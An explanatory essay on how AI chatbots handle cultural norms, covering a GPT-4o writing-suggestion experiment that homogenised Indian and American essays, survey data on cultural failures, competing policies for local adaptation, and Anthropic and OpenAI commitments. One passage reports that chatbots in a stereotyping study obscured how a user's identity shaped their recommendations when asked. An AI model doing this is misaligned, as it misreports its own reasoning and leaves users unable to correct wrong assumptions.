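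Researchers recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in one country their whole lives. Each person wrote four short texts in English, three about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. While writing, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the tab key. The others wrote without suggestions.

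The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. No Indian participant wrote about the first public figure it suggested to them. Most people ignored these early suggestions, and Christmas was only slightly more common as a topic among Indians with AI (13.9 percent) than among those without it (12.5 percent). But three Indian essays written with AI were about sushi, compared with none written without it.

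To measure style, Agarwal and colleagues had software turn each essay into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared every Indian essay with every American one on the same topic. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. They expressed this as an effect size:

d = (average with AI − average without AI) ÷ standard deviation = 0.44

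If the similarities follow bell curves, an Indian and an American essay written with AI would be more alike than a pair written without it about 62 percent of the time.

GPT-4o's suggestions brought Indians' essays closer to what Americans wrote unaided (d = 0.22), but they also brought Americans' essays slightly closer to what Indians wrote unaided (d = 0.12). They made Americans write more like each other too. Part of the convergence is therefore towards GPT-4o's own style, and Indians' essays moved only modestly further than Americans'. Indians accepted more suggestions, so AI supplied 53 percent of their text, compared with 42 percent for Americans. That could have moved their essays further even if the suggestions had favoured neither country.

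The results look more certain than they are, because the significance tests treated thousands of pairs of essays as separate observations. The 2,784 pairs written without AI came from only 53 people.

The team also trained a simple classifier to guess whether an Indian or an American had written a text. Its accuracy fell from 90.6 percent without AI suggestions to 83.5 percent with them. For the email to a boss, which has no mention of food or festivals that could reveal the writer's country, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55 percent of the emails written with AI, so little difference between the two groups remained. Corrected grammar doesn't explain this, since the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries.

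Some cultural detail was missing from the essays written with AI suggestions. One Indian participant, writing without AI, described Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Lakshmi with the family, light earthen lamps and honour cows. Another, writing with AI, mentioned lamps and fireworks, but the suggestions added that Diwali was full of "happiness and warmth", which would suit almost any holiday. A participant writing alone described biryani in the style of the Malabar coast, with nutmeg, lemon pickle and date chutney. An essay written with suggestions described biryani's "rich flavors and spices", which is closer to how a restaurant menu might describe it to foreigners.

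Indians finished 35 percent faster with the tool and Americans 30 percent faster, though each accepted suggestion helped Indians less. *Fluent but Foreign*, a later experiment with Indian-built models, found the same kind of Westernised and exotic phrasing, so developers can't assume that switching to a local model would prevent it.

### How often users notice a failure

For *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026), Cohere, which develops multilingual models, surveyed 81 people from more than 22 countries. Of these, 63 percent said that an AI system had violated their cultural norms at least once, and 38 percent gave AI less than 5 out of 10 for understanding their culture. A speaker of Kajkavian, a Croatian dialect, could not find out whether the number 11 tram was running, although similar questions about a Toronto subway line worked even when they used the line's nicknames.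 An Egyptian who asked in English what a wedding costs received estimates unrelated to local prices.

Cohere recruited volunteers through social media and research networks. Half of them worked in technology or engineering, and people with a complaint may have been more likely to respond. Cohere also overstates some results. It reports that 67 percent expressed "moderate to strong agreement" that AI would marginalise their culture or reduce it to stereotypes, but this includes everyone who chose the midpoint of a five-point scale.

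Even a perfect sample wouldn't turn "at least once" into a failure rate. If each conversation has a chance p of violating someone's norms, the chance of at least one violation in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an average of one conversation in 365 contained a violation, someone who had one conversation a day for a year would have a 63 percent chance of meeting at least one. Cohere's figure is therefore compatible with failures that are quite rare per conversation, but also with much more common ones that people didn't recognise. The Indonesian man noticed that the advice he got was foreign, but Barkin suspects that many users wouldn't, and the Indian writers had little reason to wonder what they would have written without suggestions.

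Switching languages may hide further problems. Among participants whose first language wasn't English, 89.5 percent said they switched to another language when using AI, usually English, mainly because they expected better answers. Switching may be sensible for coding, which many of them did, but the taarof results suggest it could give an Iranian considerably worse advice on how to answer an invitation.

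Developers could measure the rate of cultural failures directly by having people from users' own cultures review a random sample of conversations, with the users' permission. The sample would have to be large. If one conversation in 365 went wrong, a sample of 1,000 would contain about three failures, too few to compare India with Indonesia or one version of a model with the next. Anthropic's study of values in 20 languages began with more than 300,000 conversations, so large enough samples exist.

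## How far a model should adapt to local norms

People who review conversations for cultural failures first have to agree on what the model should have done. Suppose the niece writes that she knows how her family refuses an elder, but finds it dishonest and wants to tell her uncle no plainly. One reviewer might fail a model for writing the refusal, and another for trying to talk her out of sending it. More research on her country wouldn't settle this, because the reviewers could agree on every fact about her family and still disagree about whose norms should count.

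### Five possible answers

One option is to give a model the same values everywhere. The best argument for this is that it can protect people whom local norms treat badly. If a woman asks whether it was her fault that her husband hit her, the answer shouldn't depend on how many of her neighbours would blame her. A uniform policy is also predictable and leaves governments no room to bargain for a weaker version. But someone has to choose the values, and on subjects such as homosexuality some models already give more uniform answers than any population does. Developers can also mistake a local norm for a universal value. For example, most people may value honesty, but only some groups think honesty requires saying no plainly.

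Under a more flexible policy, the model adapts its manner but not its substance. It changes its tone, formality and examples to suit the reader, and keeps its facts and conclusions the same. Readers are then more likely to understand the message correctly, and nobody gets different facts because of where they live. But manner and substance are hard to separate. In the niece's family, most of the problem is who speaks to the uncle and how plainly.

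Much research on cultural alignment assumes that a model should follow the local majority, since it scores models by their distance from a country's average. This has democratic appeal, because the people who live under a norm have a better claim to set it than a company abroad. It also produces the fewest mistakes when a model knows only the user's country. Suppose 70 percent of people there hold a norm. A model that applies it to everyone is wrong for 30 percent of users. If the model instead applied the norm to a random 70 percent of users, it would be wrong for

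0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

or 42 percent. But under the majority policy, the mistakes all affect the same people. Everyone who rejects the norm gets unsuitable advice every time, and they may have the most reason to ask a chatbot instead of a relative.

A model could also follow each individual's stated wishes. The niece knows her uncle, will live with the result, and doesn't need an outsider to tell her what people like her want. Yao and colleagues object that individual preferences alone can't determine appropriate behaviour in social situations, which also depends on relationships and shared expectations. The uncle, for example, has not agreed to a new way of refusing. They add that learning each user's values takes a lot of personal data. Many users also never state a wish, so a model still needs a default.

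Finally, the communities concerned could set the norms. For example, Dalit organisations could advise on whether an editing tool may delete "Dalit" from someone's biography. They know things that a national survey misses and have a direct stake in the result. This approach also gives a say to groups too small to form a national majority. But someone has to decide who belongs to a community and who speaks for it. The niece and her uncle belong to the same community, but he is more likely to sit on its committees.

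### Where the answers diverge

Three cases show how much the choice matters. In one, a student asks for comments on a thesis chapter whose main comparison doesn't work. In another, the niece asks for a direct refusal. In the last, a 19-year-old man asks whether something is wrong with him because he is attracted to men. He lives in a country where sex between men is a crime and most people consider it immoral.

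| Policy | Thesis chapter | Niece | Young man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same values everywhere | Explains the flaw in the same style as anywhere else | Writes the direct refusal | Tells him nothing is wrong with him |
| Adapt manner only | Explains the flaw in a tone that suits local readers | Supports the refusal but may soften her words | Tells him the same, more carefully |
| Local majority | Uses the tone of local teachers | Steers her towards an indirect refusal | Condemns homosexuality or avoids the subject |
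| Stated wishes | Uses whatever tone the student asks for | Writes the direct refusal | Depends on what he wants from the conversation |
| Community norms | Uses a tone that local students and teachers have agreed on | Depends on whether young people had a say | Depends on which community had a say |

The policies hardly conflict over the thesis as long as the student learns that the comparison fails, because a student who asks for gentle criticism isn't asking to be misled. They would seriously conflict only if local teachers were so indirect that a model copying them would hide the flaw.

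A model that treats plain speaking as a universal value and one that follows the user's stated wishes would write the niece the same message. If her brother asked for help with an indirect refusal, though, the first model might push him to be direct too. Adapting only the manner to local norms works badly for the niece, because the manner is what she wants to change. The majority's norm is still useful for predicting consequences. A model could mention once that her uncle may take a plain no as a break with him, and then write what she asked for. That seems the best answer for an adult deciding about her own money and relationships. It would be less clear if she were 14 or if her relatives had threatened her.

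The young man's question has factual, practical and moral parts, which call for different treatment. No major medical classification lists homosexuality as a disorder, and this is equally true in his country. A model that followed the majority view there would let public opinion change a medical answer. The practical advice does have to change, because "talk to your parents" or "contact a local support group" is ordinary advice in Amsterdam but could get him arrested or hurt in his country.

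The son may be religious and want to think through the moral question of how to live by his faith. A model can help him with that without telling him he is ill. But his father might ask for help writing a letter that tells him he is ill. The father can decide how to live his own life, but his wishes don't change the medical facts or entitle him to harm his son. A policy of following users' stated wishes therefore needs a limit where doing so would harm someone else.

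### What Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to

The two companies' written policies combine several of these approaches. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) gives a lot of weight to the individual. Claude should respect people's decisions about matters "within their own life and purview", so it can voice concerns but should still help. It should also ask about genuine ambiguities and avoid moralising when nobody has asked for ethical guidance. These instructions all support writing the niece's message.

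Askell and Carlsmith hold Claude to a standard of honesty that they describe as higher than that of many people. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as saying that it loves a gift it dislikes. It can be tactful with the student but can't praise the failed comparison. The rule applies less obviously to ritual politeness, because it covers what Claude sincerely asserts, and in taarof both people know that the words aren't literal. A model unfamiliar with the ritual could treat an expected courtesy as a lie.

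Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to withhold its opinions on contested political topics such as abortion by default, though it can discuss the arguments. Applying this to homosexuality requires deciding where the topic counts as contested. In some countries most people accept homosexuality, in others most reject it, and elsewhere opinion is divided. If Claude went by local opinion, it would share its view with some users and withhold it from others who asked the same question. A single standard would avoid that inconsistency, but someone would have to choose whose disagreements count.

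OpenAI's policy on localised products is close to the view that a model should adapt its manner but not its substance. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, 2026) says localisation can affect language or tone but can't change "the substance or balance of facts presented". The company is testing this approach with a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. Adapting lessons for these students is easier than answering the young man's question.

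Local law can still require OpenAI to leave information out of a reply. When it does, the company commits to telling the user in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. In a country that bans favourable information about homosexuality, a user would at least know that the answer was incomplete. OpenAI also commits to giving people easy access to reliable safety-critical information, but doesn't explain what happens if the law bans information a user needs to stay safe.

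These commitments apply to OpenAI's own consumer products. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, encourages outside developers to follow them but doesn't require it (OpenAI, 2025). A local company could therefore use the same model in a product that follows majority opinion more closely, within OpenAI's usage policies and the Spec's fixed rules. Those rules forbid helping with persecution, so the product could not legitimately help the authorities hunt for gay people.

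OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that capable models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision adds a default of following relevant social norms and removes most detailed rules on style, so that style can adapt to what people prefer. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but a model shouldn't assume they want one because it expects them to like it. Guessing that a user comes from a conservative country therefore doesn't justify condemning homosexuality. The model isn't meant to avoid the subject either, since OpenAI's earlier post *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encourages answering culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully, without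 promoting an agenda.

The revision also covers the niece's situation fairly well. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model can raise consequences a person may have overlooked, such as regret over an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the person might eventually decide as their decision. The default of following social norms could favor the family's norm over the niece's wishes, but it shouldn't outweigh a clear request from her. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases. The niece's case would be a better example than most, because respecting her family's norm and respecting her wishes lead to different messages.

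### What the models do

None of these documents is evidence of how models actually behave. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' detailed specifications and what their models do.

The published experiments mostly tested models that predate the current policies. In Pourdavood's tests, Claude Sonnet 4's positions rarely changed with the user's country, which is closer to uniform values than to the emphasis on individual choice in today's constitution. ChatGPT's answers were similarly uniform across languages when Piper asked it about a gay son.

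Models' manner has varied more, without any clear policy behind it. Claude, for example, was warmer in Hindi than in Russian. The lower scores models gave homosexuality in Arabic look more like a change of substance. OpenAI's models didn't clearly breach the company's localisation policy here, because the policy covers the facts a localised product presents, and in the test the models gave an opinion on a scale.

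The three cases could test the current policies more directly. Researchers could give a model two versions of the niece's message that differ only in whether she wants to refuse directly or indirectly, then repeat the pair with different countries named. Under both companies' policies, her stated wish should determine the draft. If the country's name changed the draft more than her wish did, the model would be relying on an assumption about her group instead.

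### Guessing who the user is

A model often has only a name, a language or a location to go on when it adapts. Even a good guess about someone's background can be a poor guide to what they want. Suppose a name makes a Vietnamese background 80 percent likely, 60 percent of people with that background follow a certain family norm, and 20 percent of other people do. The chance that this user follows it is

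0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

A model could be confident about a user's background and still do little better than chance at guessing whether that user follows a particular norm. This is why CCBench included simulated users who avoid some of their culture's norms.

Guesses can also produce stereotypes that users have no way of noticing. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots' recommendations for users from four American racial groups. The models, which included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5, gave racially stereotyped recommendations whether users stated their identity or only hinted at it. When users asked, the models tended to obscure identity's influence on their answers. The experiment concerned race in one country and models that are now old, but the lack of openness would be a problem anywhere, because users can't correct a wrong assumption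 if they don't know the model has made it.

Bicultural people are especially easy to misread. A woman in Toronto with Korean parents might want blunt comments on her thesis and careful help with a letter to her grandmother, and might ask for both in English. A model could infer one set of norms from her name and another from her location, and either could be wrong for a particular request. Averaging the two would not help, because she doesn't want moderately blunt advice in either case.

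Even a correct guess could be dangerous for the young man. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, describes new rules on how OpenAI's models should use memories and other context. In one example, a woman who has told the model that she is pregnant later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal her pregnancy. The same rule should keep the young man's question out of a letter to his landlord.

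Several of the other rules apply to cultural guesses. According to KIberblick, a model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. The model should not treat a one-time request as a lasting preference, and if something is unclear or sensitive, it should state its assumption or ask. For example, if the niece once asked for a very deferential letter to her grandfather, the model shouldn't assume she wants to defer to her uncle.

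A model that ignores every cue about a user's culture falls back on its default, which isn't neutral. A blanket correction for stereotypes doesn't solve the problem either. Google tried one in Gemini, which then produced images of Black Nazi soldiers. A model can give a user named Antoine a temperature in Celsius without asking where he lives, because he will notice a mistake at once. Advice on whether to defer to a parent is harder to check and can do lasting damage, so the model should base it on better evidence than his name.

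### Whose norms should count

Researchers who ask communities directly must also decide who belongs. For Re³Culture, a dataset of values in everyday situations, Yao and colleagues recruited more than 150 people in each of four Asian cultures. They checked nationality, ethnicity, country and length of residence, main language, family background and the culture people said they identified with, and accepted those whose answers were consistent. A chatbot that relies on a surname has far less evidence of a user's culture. But requiring consistent answers may have excluded people like the woman in Toronto, so the dataset probably describes bicultural users least well.

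The choice of situations can also affect what a model learns. Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to remove questions with purely factual answers or implausible situations, and compared several models' answers to find questions on which cultures might differ. Participants then kept a question only if they rated it at least 4 for importance to their culture, difference from other cultures and plausibility in real life. This avoids wasting people's time on questions that everyone answers alike. But because the questions were selected for disagreement, the dataset can't show how much the four cultures differ in general, and a model trained on it might predict disagreement where there is little.

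Yao and colleagues want models to match the full range of judgements within a community, not only the majority's. This protects minorities better than matching an average does, but a single reply still has to recommend something. Suppose 60 percent of a community would advise the niece to be indirect and 40 percent would advise her to be direct. A model that gave each kind of advice in that proportion would match the community perfectly and still often go against her wishes. Information about the range is more useful for deciding when to ask a question or offer two drafts than for setting how often to give each kind of advice.

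Communities also have no formal place in how companies govern their models. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. OpenAI takes account of what its teams hear from people around the world, and its programme for adapting models to particular countries responds to requests from governments. A government can speak for schools and hospitals, but it represents gay people poorly if it prosecutes them.

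### Turning norms into rules that can be tested

Even when a community has agreed on its norms, developers still need rules specific enough to check. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, propose a five-stage process, known as SLEEC. A team lists what a system can detect and do, then writes rules with users, lawyers, ethicists and other interested people. It checks the rules for problems, builds them into the system, and verifies that the system obeys them. Their example is a care robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments.

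To write the rules, the team replaces each abstract principle with something the robot can detect. For example, it replaces respect for autonomy with whether the person agrees to a call for help. Each rule links an event to a response, as in "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes". Another requires the robot to call for help within four minutes of finding someone on the floor. If the person doesn't agree to the call, the robot must not make it during those four minutes.

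Software can find conflicts between such rules. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds one minute after a fall and the person has refused help. The fire rule requires the robot to call for help by the third minute, but the fall rule forbids a call until the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues resolved this by shortening the ban to one minute. In a second check, they found that the robot could never call for help when someone was unconscious, because that person couldn't agree to it. They therefore limited the ban to people who respond, so the robot also needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive.

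These checks catch mistakes that sensible people make when each writes one reasonable rule. But the fix for the fire case also weakened the person's refusal when there is no fire, because the ban now expires after one minute instead of four. An exception for fires would have resolved the conflict and kept the longer ban. Software can detect that two rules conflict, but the people involved still have to decide which value should take priority.

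Calinescu and colleagues don't work through a cultural norm, but a rule for the niece's chatbot might look like this:

when UserAsksToRefuseElder then OfferIndirectDraft, unless userWantsDirectRefusal then WriteDirectDraft

A tester could run hundreds of conversations and count how often the chatbot broke the rule. The hard part is setting userWantsDirectRefusal correctly, because the chatbot has to interpret from the niece's message whether she wants a direct refusal, whereas a smoke detector gives a simple signal. A proof that the rules are consistent doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will interpret her correctly. The rule also makes an indirect draft the default for people who haven't stated a preference. That may suit her community but not someone else's, so the developers would still have to decide when the rule applies.

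Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that people interpret the same value differently, that no set of rules can cover every situation, and that a user's preferences may not be known until the system is in use. Letting a system update its rules at that point without losing the guarantees from earlier checks is still an unsolved problem. They recommend cancelling a project if the people involved can't agree on its requirements, and they count that as a good outcome. A care provider can decide not to buy a robot, but a general chatbot already has users on every side of the disagreement about homosexuality, so its developer has to choose how it answers the young man before those users agree.
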